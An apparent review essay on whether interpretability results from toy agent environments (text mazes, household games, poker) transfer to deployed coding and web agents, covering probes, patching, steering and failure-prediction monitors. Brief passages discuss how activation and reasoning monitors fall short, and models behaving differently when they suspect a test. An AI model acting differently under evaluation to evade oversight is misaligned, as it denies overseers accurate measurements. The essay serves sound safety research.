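# Do interpretability findings from toy agent environments transfer to real deployments?

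## Toy environments, deployments and what could carry over

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. Researchers record the numbers that pass through a trained network, work out what information they carry, and test how the network uses it. Most of the field's results concern language models that answer one prompt at a time. Much less work covers language model agents, which take many steps and see the result of each. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues found in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that the existing work on agents was confined to toy environments and static settings. There is also a little work on agents that edit real code.

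Whether toy results hold for agents that fix software or browse the web for real users depends on exactly what a researcher claims about the network and how the real setting differs from the toy one.

### Agents and toy environments

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. An agent is a language model that repeatedly reads an observation, chooses an action, and sees the result. Aghzal and colleagues write this loop as equations. The history hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) adds the newest observation xₜ to everything the agent has already seen. The policy aₜ = π(hₜ, xₜ) picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, Eₜ₊₁ = f(Eₜ, aₜ), which produces the next observation. The model computes π, but f describes the world outside the model (a game engine, a website, a company's servers), so measurements inside the network do not cover it. A trajectory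 is the full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in one run.

A toy environment is a small artificial task with known rules and a known correct answer. One example is ALFWorld, a household simulated in text. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reproduces an opening that lists furniture including a bed, two desks, six drawers and a safe, and sets the task "put a mug in desk". The agent picks from a printed list of moves such as "go to drawer 4". All moves follow a short set of templates, such as "go to", "open" and "take", and *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) says this simplicity helps with controlled experiments. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the game engine puts objects in random places and hides them until the agent goes there. The agent therefore starts without knowing where the mug is,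 though the researcher can look it up.

Researchers like such games because they can control everything in them. They can move the mug from one drawer to another and leave every other word alone, so that any change in the network must come from the mug. They can often compute the best move, which lets them judge each action as right or wrong. Runs are also easy to repeat. For their text mazes, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, computed the best route with a standard search algorithm and ran the agent ten times on each maze. But this simplicity may remove whatever makes real work hard. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that studying small toy models, or selected subtasks in larger models, may encourage methods that fail in the settings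 that matter for safety.

Deployment means using an agent on open-ended tasks where its actions affect real users, software or organisations. Much of the available evidence comes from benchmarks that fall between toy environments and deployments. These give the agent a copy of a real code repository and grade its work with a test suite, but nobody depends on the outcome.

### What each tool shows

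An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) studies two models whose activations each have 2,048 entries. All the tools below either read activations or change them.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as the location of the goal, from a network's activations. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in a form the classifier can extract, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues treat probe results as correlations that are useful for forming hypotheses but sometimes spurious, because activations have so many dimensions that a classifier can find patterns by luck. Researchers can check for this by retraining the probe on shuffled labels. When Silva and colleagues did so, their probes did no better than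 chance.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another, to test whether they cause a behaviour. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tried it on short texts about beakers of coloured liquid. They ran the language model T5 on a text in which beaker 1 ends up empty, and replaced its activations for beaker 2 with those from a text in which beaker 2 ends up empty. T5 then wrote continuations consistent with both beakers being empty 75% of the time, compared with 38% without the swap. Such results are causal evidence, but only for inputs that come in matched pairs like these.

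Steering adds a direction to a model's activations during a run to change its behaviour. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used it to make Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 end a couplet with a mouse instead of a rabbit, and succeeded about half the time. This shows that the direction can change the output, but the model may rely on something else without steering.

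A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. To find one, researchers choose a task and a dataset, intervene on components to identify the relevant ones, and then test hypotheses about what each does. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a circuit can match the network's average behaviour over the dataset and still poorly explain what happens on any single input.

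A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to split activations into many features, few of them active at once. People or other models label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. An active feature suggests what the activation contains, though the label is an interpretation. A missing feature is very weak evidence that the activation lacks that content, because an SAE learns what is common in its training text. Aghzal and colleagues expect SAEs trained without agent data to struggle with goal tracking and tool choice.

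A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure as the fraction of variance explained, or 1 minus the ratio of the squared rebuilding error to the variance of the activations. A score of 1 means perfect rebuilding, and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation. Their NLAs score 0.6 to 0.8, but a high score does not mean the descriptions are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in which an NLA first trained on deliberately false descriptions scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Normal NLAs also make false statements, so Fraser-Taliente and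 colleagues read the descriptions for recurring themes and check them by other methods.

### Four claims of rising strength

A finding transfers if it is made in one setting and also holds in another. "The agent represents where the goal is" is too vague to test for transfer because it can mean several things. The weakest claim is that a probe can decode the goal's location from the agent's activations. A stronger claim is that the agent uses this information, so changing those activations changes how it acts. A still more ambitious claim is that a detector built on the finding gives correct answers on new cases, with few enough false alarms to be worth running. The most valuable claim for people who operate agents is that readings of the agent's activations predict failures before they happen.

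These claims are ordered by ambition, but one does not logically imply the next. A detector can work by tracking a correlation that the model never uses, as long as the correlation persists in the new setting. Sharkey and colleagues allow that this is sometimes acceptable. A property can also influence every action an agent takes and have nothing to do with why the agent fails.

Each claim needs its own test because each depends on something different staying the same. For decoding to transfer, the information only has to be present in some form in the new setting, since researchers can train a new probe there. For causal use to transfer, later parts of the network must still use the information in the same way. A detector's original direction and alarm threshold must both still work, because its users will not retrain it for every new repository. Failure prediction transfers only if agents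 in the new setting fail for the same reasons.

A failure predictor can score well by recognizing which tasks are hard, even if it can't tell which attempts at a given task will fail. Researchers usually score predictors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run is rated riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is coin-flipping and 1 is perfect. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the example of an agent that attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A predictor could ignore the runs themselves and assign each one the failure rate of its task. Of the 100 possible pairs of a failed and a successful run, it would rank 81 correctly, tie on 18, which count half, and get one wrong, for an AUROC of 0.90.

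This kind of predictor, which does not watch the run, scored 0.945 on full benchmarks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts at the same task by the same model, and found that monitors that did watch the run, including probes on activations, scored only 0.50 to 0.55 early in the run. The signal grew later in the run and was stronger for weaker agents. But stopping bad runs early saved resources only once a monitor's score reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, so a monitor can score very well on pooled results and still be useless for deciding whether to interrupt an agent.

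### How a deployment can differ

The deployed network may be a different model from the one studied, and it is not obvious what it means for two models to share a mechanism, since the numbering of a network's parts is largely arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways they might match: what the parts do, when they emerge in training, where they sit in the network, how they connect to other parts, and what region of weight space they occupy. He tested two of these on components that attend to the previous token, using the Pythia family of small language models. Versions trained from different random starting points developed these components at nearly the same stage, after about 2 billion tokens, but the components' positions varied more. So even between near-identical networks, a finding may transfer in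 one respect while its transfer in another is doubtful.

The inputs and tasks will also differ. A household game mentions a few kinds of furniture and allows a fixed set of moves, whereas a coding agent has to work with whatever programmers have written. This difference between the inputs a method was built on and the inputs it is used on is called distribution shift. It affects probes, SAEs and steering directions, and it can occur even when the model stays the same.

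Real trajectories are also longer. In a toy environment, an agent can move a mug to a desk in a handful of steps. The coding agents studied by Silva and colleagues took a median of 52. Among the failed attempts collected in *SWE-Residual* (2026), the median was 134 steps on the benchmark DeepSWE, though only 24 on Terminal-Bench. Long trajectories are a problem for interpretability tools as well as for the agent. Aghzal and colleagues point out that activation patching needs a fixed baseline run for comparison, but an agent's context changes after every action, so no two steps share a baseline. The effects of a wrong decision may also appear many steps later, in which case analyzing the step where the failure became visible will miss its cause.

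Finally, deployed agents act on things that people care about. A false alarm interrupts someone's work, and a missed problem may lose them data. The outside world also changes independently of the agent. In an example from Aghzal and colleagues, a web agent performs identical internal computations before and after a website update but gets different outcomes. A model may also recognise, whether or not it says so, that it may be in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If that recognition changes behaviour, a finding from a test may describe only how the model behaves in tests.

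### The mug and the bug

Suppose a team trains a probe on an agent in a text-based household to predict where a mug is. The team hopes a similar probe can predict where a bug is when an agent is repairing a large code repository.

Decoding the mug's location is easy to test because the answer is one of perhaps twenty pieces of furniture and the game engine supplies the correct label at every step. But the agent's text contains no trace of the true location until the agent has found the mug, so before then the probe can at best pick up the agent's guess. In the closest real experiment, Li and colleagues probed T5 on TextWorld, a generator of text games with rooms and containers. Their probe got every fact right for 96.9% of objects. A baseline that ignored the language model and named each object's most common state was right for 81.8%, so much of the probe's score comes from the predictability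 of the game.

No engine can supply the bug's true location. *Where's the Bug?* (Stein, Wayne and colleagues, 2025) defines a bug's location as the line whose modification would remove it, and notes that most real bugs involve several lines. Two competent programmers might fix the same bug in different files. If the bug probe fails, the team will not know whether the network lacks the information or the labels are poor. Silva and colleagues avoided this problem by probing for whether the current code passes its tests, which a machine can check. Their probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 and worked across two benchmarks without retraining. This is good evidence that decoding is possible on real code, but it does not show that a probe can locate a bug.

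To test causal use, the team could run the household game once with the mug in drawer 3 and once with it on the desk. After the agent has seen the mug in both runs, they would copy the activations from the drawer run into the desk run and watch whether the agent walks to the drawer. For the bug, they could plant the same fault in either of two files and do the same kind of swap at the opening step. After that, the two agents would open different files and run different commands, so the runs would stop matching. The result would also come from planted faults, which may not resemble the ones programmers make by accident.

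The bug probe's weakest part seems to be its detector. Stein and colleagues trained a simple linear probe on a standard set of Java bugs, and its top-ranked line was faulty in 27.9% of cases. On bugs from a later release of the same collection, that fell to 15.6%, slightly below the 16.6% expected from random guessing. Their own, more elaborate probe also dropped, from 33.4% to 24.6%, but stayed above chance. On pieces of code of 60 lines or more, every method they tried was close to random. The language models in these tests were reading isolated functions, and an agent that can run tests and search files may have better information about the fault. Still, a large repository has many thousands of lines, and a mug probe working in every new kitchen is no evidence that a bug probe would work on code of that length.

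If both detectors did work, the mug probe might predict some failures, since an agent whose activations point to drawer 3 when the mug is on the desk will probably search the wrong place. Li and colleagues left open whether errors in a model's output come from errors in its internal picture. An agent can also represent the mug's location correctly and still fail by putting the mug on the shelf. The coding agent has many more ways to fail after it finds the bug: it can write a bad fix, break another feature, or misread the user's request. To learn whether the bug probe predicts any of these failures, the team would have to run the agent many times on the same bug and compare the probe's readings from failed and successful runs.

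## What has been found inside language model agents in toy text environments

Several studies from 2026 have recorded the activations of language model agents in mazes, household games, card games and simulated shops. They mostly found that probes can extract a good deal of information about the game from the activations, but that changing those activations affects the agent's behaviour much less than one might expect. The most detailed is the maze study by Arghal and colleagues, who used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights.

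### An agent in a text maze

The agent sees a square grid as text, with "#" for a wall, "_" for an open cell, "G" for the goal and "A" for its own position. Each cell is exactly one token, so tokenization cannot obscure the layout. At every step, the agent gets the whole current grid, reasons in words, and answers with up, down, left or right.

Arghal and colleagues used grids of 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 cells a side, with six wall densities from 0 (an open room) to 1 (a maze with no loops). They used ten random grids for each combination of size and density, 300 in all. They stopped a run once it had taken 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in the densest mazes.

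Researchers also tested the agent on versions of each maze that were reflected, rotated by 90 degrees, transposed, or had the start and goal swapped. These changes preserve the maze's difficulty, and none of them significantly changed the agent's performance. So the agent probably does not rely on a crude habit such as drifting towards one corner. This is a narrow kind of robustness, though, because the altered grids were all still mazes in the same notation.

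The agent could see every cell of these grids. The team had first tried covering the grid in fog that lifted within three cells of the agent. In the fog, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps and headed for dead ends it had already seen, even with more reasoning and a full record of its past moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. These failures made it hard to tell whether an agent lacked ability or was not pursuing the goal, so the researchers left the fog for later work.

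Giving the model a complete map of the maze made the measurements cleaner, but it meant the model didn't have to remember, explore or revise its beliefs. A coding agent in an unfamiliar repository has to do all three. The maze results therefore provide little evidence about how a model keeps track of things it cannot currently see.

### The useless key

In some of the mazes, a locked door blocked the only route, and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key in place. The agent still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

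The 75% figure is less striking than it sounds. About 97% of all moves in these mazes were optimal, so wrong steps towards the key made up only around 2% of the total. A random wrong step would also bring the agent closer to any given cell up to half the time, so the 75% should be compared with a baseline of roughly 50%.

A third set of mazes had two equally short routes, with a key on one of them. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent with no preference would do so about half the time, but a general bias toward one side of the grid could also explain the result. The agent reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% on identical grids without it. Over about 100 pairs of runs, that is a difference of about four runs, which could easily be chance. Its individual moves were slightly more accurate with the key (76.0%) than without it (74.3%). These results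 are therefore better evidence that the key attracts the agent than that it does any harm.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that the instruction to take the shortest route does not fully suppress this association. But the prompt also included the rules that keys unlock doors and that the agent must pick up the key before it can open one, and the agent may have applied these rules too broadly. Removing them from the prompt, or replacing the key with a meaningless symbol, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

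If the habit comes from training, it is a good candidate for transfer, because an association stored in the weights is present in every task the model does, whereas its representation of a particular maze exists only while it is reading that maze. A coding agent, for example, might run an unnecessary setup script because most projects need one. Nobody has tested whether models that go after useless keys do anything like this. The finding is also purely behavioural so far, because the researchers did not trace the attraction to any activations. There is therefore no known internal pattern to look for in another setting.

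### Maps and plans in the activations

Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations to find out what it represents about the maze. They recorded them at the last three tokens of the prompt, before the agent began to reason, and again at the last three tokens before it answered. They then used a probe to classify one cell at a time, from these activations and the cell's coordinates, as the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or outside the grid. They repeated this for every cell to produce a map, an approach they adapted from work on a network trained on Othello moves.

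A probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units labelled about 70% of cells correctly, and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. A linear probe reached 39.1% on those grids, so the model seems to encode the layout in a way that a linear probe cannot easily read. The map is coarse, because the better probe found the goal's cell 83–99% of the time and the agent's cell 72–100% of the time but also put those labels on neighbouring cells. When limited to one cell, it was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. It was less accurate on walls.

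A probe trained on coordinates alone would be a fairer baseline than the 20% expected from guessing among five labels. A probe that receives coordinates can learn regularities of the grids, such as walls along the border, without any information from the model.

The team also tried to decode the agent's next ten moves. Their decoder predicted all ten at once, because one that predicted them in sequence could build a plausible route out of its own earlier guesses. The results before and after reasoning differed in an interesting way:

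| What the decoder had to get right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| All of the first five moves | 7.3% | lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

After the model reasoned, the decoder was more accurate on sequences of up to four moves and less accurate on longer ones. The map's accuracy also fell, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from the general layout towards the next action. A larger decoder was not consistently better, which is evidence against the decoder solving the maze by itself. However, routes through corridors often continue in a straight line, and the decoder could have learned that from its 3,000 training runs. This may explain some of its advantage over random guessing across five moves.

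An overlapping team found the same loss of spatial information in a second experiment. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, ran GPT-OSS-20B on a fixed 9 × 9 maze with a key and a door, and tested their probes on states that had not appeared in training. The probe's best guess was within one step of the agent's position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. Accuracy on whether the agent held the key fell from 100% to 89.5%. The prompt states whether the agent has the key, so the perfect score is unsurprising. This replication used the same model and nearly the same notation, so it does not show that other models lose the information too.

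Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the agent's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. The move it chose typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the agent explicitly committed to a move in its reasoning, and the forced choice had almost always settled before then, by a median of 523 tokens. Someone monitoring this agent by reading its reasoning would usually see the decision well after the agent had in effect made it.

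In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) probed models for facts the prompt leaves out, such as an opponent's hidden card or strategy. This is a better test of what a model works out for itself than a maze printed in full, where the answer is already in the prompt. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B in simple matrix games, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, a game in which one player hides their identity. Linear probes were more accurate than the models' stated answers on four of five hidden facts.

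They also trained the same kind of probe on the raw information in the matrix games. It did nearly as well as the original probe at estimating how often an opponent chose each action, which requires little more than counting. But it stayed near chance on the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, so the model must have done some of the inference for those. The maze map needs this sort of control. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* has a similar one, which compares its deception probes with a classifier given only fields from the prompt.

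Sobotka and colleagues also tested slightly more realistic settings. They presented the matrix games as financial decisions and The Chameleon as a hunt for a corporate spy in a shared channel, and the probing results held. This is evidence that the findings do not depend on the wording of a game. However, the rules and the information available to the agent stayed the same, and those change most in a real deployment.

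A probe can find information in a trained agent that the agent did not acquire by learning its task. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment with a language model in a synthetic environment of text-based tools. A probe for the environment's hidden state did about as well after training as it had before. The agent learned the local task but did not learn to keep the running count needed to track the hidden state.

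### Whether agents act on what the probes read

Arghal and colleagues compared the agent's moves with the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were suboptimal in the real maze, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the agent's mistakes come from an inaccurate representation of the maze and are not evidence that it wasn't pursuing the goal.

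This may be true, but errors in the probe could produce a similar pattern. The real maze generally predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did. On 11 × 11 grids, 84.1% of moves were optimal in the real maze, compared with 77.3% on the map. Most of the moves that were suboptimal on the map were optimal in the real maze. The researchers attribute the map's poorer fit to their choice of a single cell for the agent and the goal, and the fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions. But allowing more candidates makes more moves count as optimal, whatever the agent believes.

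As a more direct test, the team patched activations between runs on paired 7 × 7 mazes. The mazes in each pair differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both. Patching a single layer did not change the move in any of 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once changed it, but only at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer.

The successful patches are weaker evidence than they seem, because replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as showing the model the other maze, and replacing every layer just before the answer copies a nearly complete decision. The failed patches are also hard to interpret, because the information may be spread across layers, as Arghal and colleagues suggest. In that case, the agent could be using the map even though no single-layer patch affects its answer.

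Okcu and colleagues compared changing an agent's activations with changing its reasoning text. When they gave the agent reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that reasoning had led to, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to its own original move. Adding one sentence that endorsed the agent's second choice usually switched its preference. Even when the agent was at least 95% confident, the added sentence switched its preference 62.5% of the time.

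Editing activations was far less effective. The team chose a stretch of up to 12 reasoning tokens where a probe could estimate how decided the agent was. Steering there produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction of the same size. Replacing the activations across the whole stretch at the best layer produced it in 20.8%. For this agent, much of the decision seems to depend on the written reasoning, though other layers or kinds of edit might work better.

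They also measured how well the agent's moves fit its decoded beliefs. Let q(s) be the probability that the probe gives to state s, T(s, a) the state that follows action a, and g the value of a state, which they estimated from the agent's own choices. The gap for a chosen action a is:

R = maxₐ′ E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))], with s drawn from q.

R is zero when the agent makes the best move given the beliefs decoded by the probe. Average R fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after, even though the decoded beliefs had become vaguer. Reasoning may therefore help the agent act in line with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. These estimates are rough because the value model correctly predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing.

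The models also left useful information unused in the strategic games. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that playing the best response to the decoded belief about the opponent would have raised the model's expected payoff in about 95% of the matrix games. Steering towards a different belief moved play in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. In poker, steering had essentially no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. These representations have some causal effect on behaviour, but it is weak and depends on the game.

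### Reading success and failure

Other researchers have probed directly for whether the agent is doing well, rather than for its beliefs. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on expert runs in two text environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. In ScienceWorld, agents carry out school science experiments, such as finding out whether a fork conducts electricity.

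Success in a game is usually known only at the end, so the team needed a way to label each step. They let the agent finish the task many times from a given step and averaged the final rewards. They then used a method called conformal prediction to compare this average with the averages for known successful and failed steps. They labelled a step a success if at least 10% of the known successes scored no higher and fewer than 10% of the known failures scored at least as high. They reversed the rule for failures. Under the method's assumptions, this mislabels at most 10% of the steps of either kind. That guarantee applies only to the labels, not to the accuracy of the probes.

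Linear probes then predicted these labels from the activations at steps 2 to 10. Accuracy was 83–100% on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld tasks. On unfamiliar kinds, it was mostly 73–100%, with one score of 50%. In ALFWorld, it was 60–95%.

These results call for caution. Steps that fit neither rule get no label, so the probes were apparently judged on the clearer cases. The paper gives no score for always guessing the more common label. The test sets also look tiny. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 examples, and the step 10 scores on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks are all either 50% or 100%. The probes also did suspiciously well at step 2, when the agent had barely started, so they may have been recognising easy and hard tasks.

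Kaur and colleagues also steered the ScienceWorld agent towards success once, at step 3. Accuracy rose by 1.1%, a handful of tasks on test sets of 360 and 165. Sampling several attempts and keeping the best raised it by 2.8%, and further training raised it by up to 6.8%. They call the steering result preliminary. A random direction did as well as the chosen one in the maze experiment, so a comparison with random steering would be useful here.

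The best evidence for failure prediction in text games comes from a larger study, *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 800 runs from each of three small models in both TextCraft, a crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. After one round of TextCraft, a linear probe on Qwen-2.5-7B predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.86. In WebShop, the probe on Qwen3-1.7B began at 0.59 and reached 0.90 by the third round. Stopping runs that were predicted to fail reduced the amount of generated text by up to 60.2%, when the target was to keep 90% of the runs that would have succeeded.

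The probes also beat a monitor that used only visible signs such as error messages, response length and the model's confidence in its words. But that monitor had no access to the task description, which the activations can reflect. Some of the probes' advantage may therefore come from the differences in task difficulty that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues warn about.

The TextCraft data came from 100 tasks with eight runs each, so at most 1% of the pairs behind a first-round AUROC compare two runs of the same task. These scores therefore do not show whether the probe can tell such runs apart. Even if it cannot, skipping hopeless tasks would still save money.

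### How far the results reach

Decoding has the most support of the four claims, and the poker and matrix-game results are the most convincing because the researchers checked what a probe could do without the model. The evidence for causal use is much weaker. For detectors, Kaur and colleagues tested theirs on unfamiliar tasks, but only within the same game. Ruan and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.815 with Qwen-2.5-7B in a third environment, ALFWorld, but only after fitting new probes there, and they say that transfer without refitting remains untested. The attraction to the useless key does not belong under any of the four claims until someone finds what produces it inside the model.

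| Study | Decoding | Causal use | Detector on new cases | Failure prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arghal and colleagues | Coarse map and short plans | No effect from single layers | New mazes of the same kind | Not tested; some errors fit the decoded map |
| Okcu and colleagues | Position, key and door | Strong for text, weak for activations | New states in one maze | Not tested with activation probes |
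| Sobotka and colleagues | Hidden facts about opponents | Weak, and varies by game | New rounds and reworded games | Not tested |
| Kaur and colleagues | Success or failure of a step | Gain of 1.1% from steering | Unfamiliar tasks in one game, few examples | Possible, but task difficulty not ruled out |
| Ruan and colleagues | Eventual failure | Not tested | New tasks, with probes refitted for each game | Good across tasks, unknown within a task |

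## Three views on whether the findings carry over

Researchers disagree about how much results from mazes and household games apply to deployed agents. Some suggest that much carries over, because models reuse what they have learned. Others suggest that long agent runs break the assumptions behind the methods. A third group thinks researchers should start from the systems and behaviours that matter, and judge their work by whether it succeeds on a task. A person can hold parts of all three views without contradiction.

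### The case that much carries over

No single paper argues that findings from toy agents carry over to real deployments, but the argument's premises have defenders. One premise is that the model is the same in both settings. A team that studies GPT-OSS-20B in a maze and a company that uses it to fix software run the same weights, the numbers set during training, so any mechanism the team finds is also present in the company's copy.

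A network may contain a mechanism that it does not use on a given input, so the argument also depends on the model reusing mechanisms across tasks. Sharkey and colleagues call it a fundamental hypothesis in deep learning that networks generalise because they share computation between cases. A network with a separate routine for every task in its training data would have nothing to apply to a new task. If a model uses the same routine to keep track of a mug and an open file, studying how it tracks the mug is an easy way to learn how it tracks the file.

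Companies often train a model further before they deploy it, which changes the weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions from the original training. Researchers had deliberately given the fine-tuned models hidden or harmful behaviours. Long training on agent tasks might change a model more than this fine-tuning did.

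Another premise is that different networks tend to learn the same things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", and called this universality. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a curve. They found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said he was most struck that the connections between features also matched across models.

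Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed a related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As Trott explains, it predicts that larger models trained on more data will represent things more similarly, and they might then also develop similar mechanisms. If so, a finding from one large model would be more likely to apply to another large model than a finding from a tiny one.

Trott's most promising example is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it. Induction heads appear in models of various sizes, develop at similar points in training, and tend to sit at similar relative depths. They also always work with a component that attends to the previous token. Trott suggests that they recur partly because tracking repetition helps to predict text of almost any kind. An agent needs to look up things mentioned earlier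 in both a maze and a code repository, so by that standard a mechanism for doing this is a good candidate for transfer, and a better one than a mechanism for reading grids of "#" and "_".

The last premise is that researchers can isolate causes only where they control the setting. The psychologist Douglas Mook made a related argument when he defended artificial experiments on people as tests of explanations rather than imitations of daily life. Olah and colleagues' work on curve detectors shows how this approach can succeed. They drew artificial curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds, and found that each neuron fired only near its preferred orientation and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. Ordinary photographs confirmed that this held for natural inputs, since the ones that made the neurons fire most strongly reliably contained curves in the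 expected orientation.

Universality is the least secure of these premises. Olah and colleagues called their claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims made about cells in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong. Their evidence came from vision models. A 2023 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series from Anthropic's interpretability team, acknowledged that similar structure had been much harder to find in language models. The essay attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them.

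Some researchers now think language models are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. Shone and Dunlap argue this about individual neurons. Nick Cammarata, one of Olah's co-authors, made a broader argument of this kind in a 26,000-word post that drew both praise and scepticism, as Newsroom America noted in October 2026. If they are right, universality will be easier to test, but networks that are easy to interpret could still differ from one another.

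Even if every premise holds, a detector may still fail when the mechanism is shared. The mechanism may be in a different place in another model, or the activity around it may be very different when the same model does a different task.

### The case that agent work breaks the methods

Aghzal and colleagues argue that interpretability tools must be extended substantially before they can explain much of what agents do. They distinguish two kinds of failure. In a surface-level failure, the model makes a visible error at one point in its output, such as an invalid command or a false claim. Researchers can look for the cause in a single forward pass, the run through the network that produces one token.

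In a trajectory-level failure, every output may look sensible, but the model has decided to do the wrong thing. A coding agent might misdiagnose a bug in its first few steps and then competently rewrite a function that was never broken. Correcting its last command would not help, because the plan was already wrong.

According to Aghzal and colleagues, the field's successes rest on assumptions that such failures violate. One is localizability, the assumption that a few components or input positions are responsible for a behaviour. This assumption works well for simple facts. If a researcher replaces "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" and the model's answer changes from Paris to Rome, the researcher can tell which words matter. But an agent's decision may depend on the task description, the latest observation and dozens of earlier actions, and researchers often have no principled way to choose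 where to look.

The other assumptions are stationarity, which fails because an agent's context keeps changing, and a closed system, which fails because the outside world also affects the outcome.

Trained tools have related weaknesses. The linear structure that probes rely on can change during a conversation, and a new environment can move activations away from the region where a steering direction was found. Aghzal and colleagues support their position with an experiment on a small web agent that often tried to use nonexistent page elements.

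Sharkey and colleagues raise similar concerns about neural networks in general. Some representations may span several layers, so an edit to one layer can miss them. Networks also learn accidental regularities in their data. Some image models identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A toy environment has its own regularities, and a finding may depend on them without anyone noticing.

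Sharkey and colleagues also set a demanding standard for understanding a network: researchers should be able to use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. An explanation that predicts an agent's moves only in mazes falls well short of predicting its behaviour on arbitrary inputs.

Aghzal and colleagues doubt that more careful use of existing tools will be enough, because the partial insights these tools give have not added up to an explanation anyone can act on. They agree that testing agents' behaviour is necessary, but point out that tests may miss rare failures and cannot reveal the internal cause. They accept that better training would reduce failures, but say it might also damage a model's representations in ways that the tests don't detect. They hope that researchers will eventually be able to monitor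 the mechanisms a model uses to commit to a plan, and stop failures before they happen.

This is a strong argument about explaining long failures, but it does not cleanly separate toy environments from deployments. In Arghal and colleagues' fully visible mazes, each move was close to a separate, static problem, and matched pairs were easy to build. Yet single-layer patching still failed, which suggests that localizability can fail in a toy environment too. Researchers can also build matched pairs for a real coding task if they study only its opening step.

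### The case for starting from the problems that matter

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, explains why their team changed direction. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. It now tries to solve problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.

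Progress towards complete understanding had disappointed them, and most existing techniques struggled with large models, complex environments, agentic behaviour and long reasoning, but partial understanding had already proved useful. They therefore recommend choosing a goal that matters for safety, then a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models and that tracks progress towards the goal.

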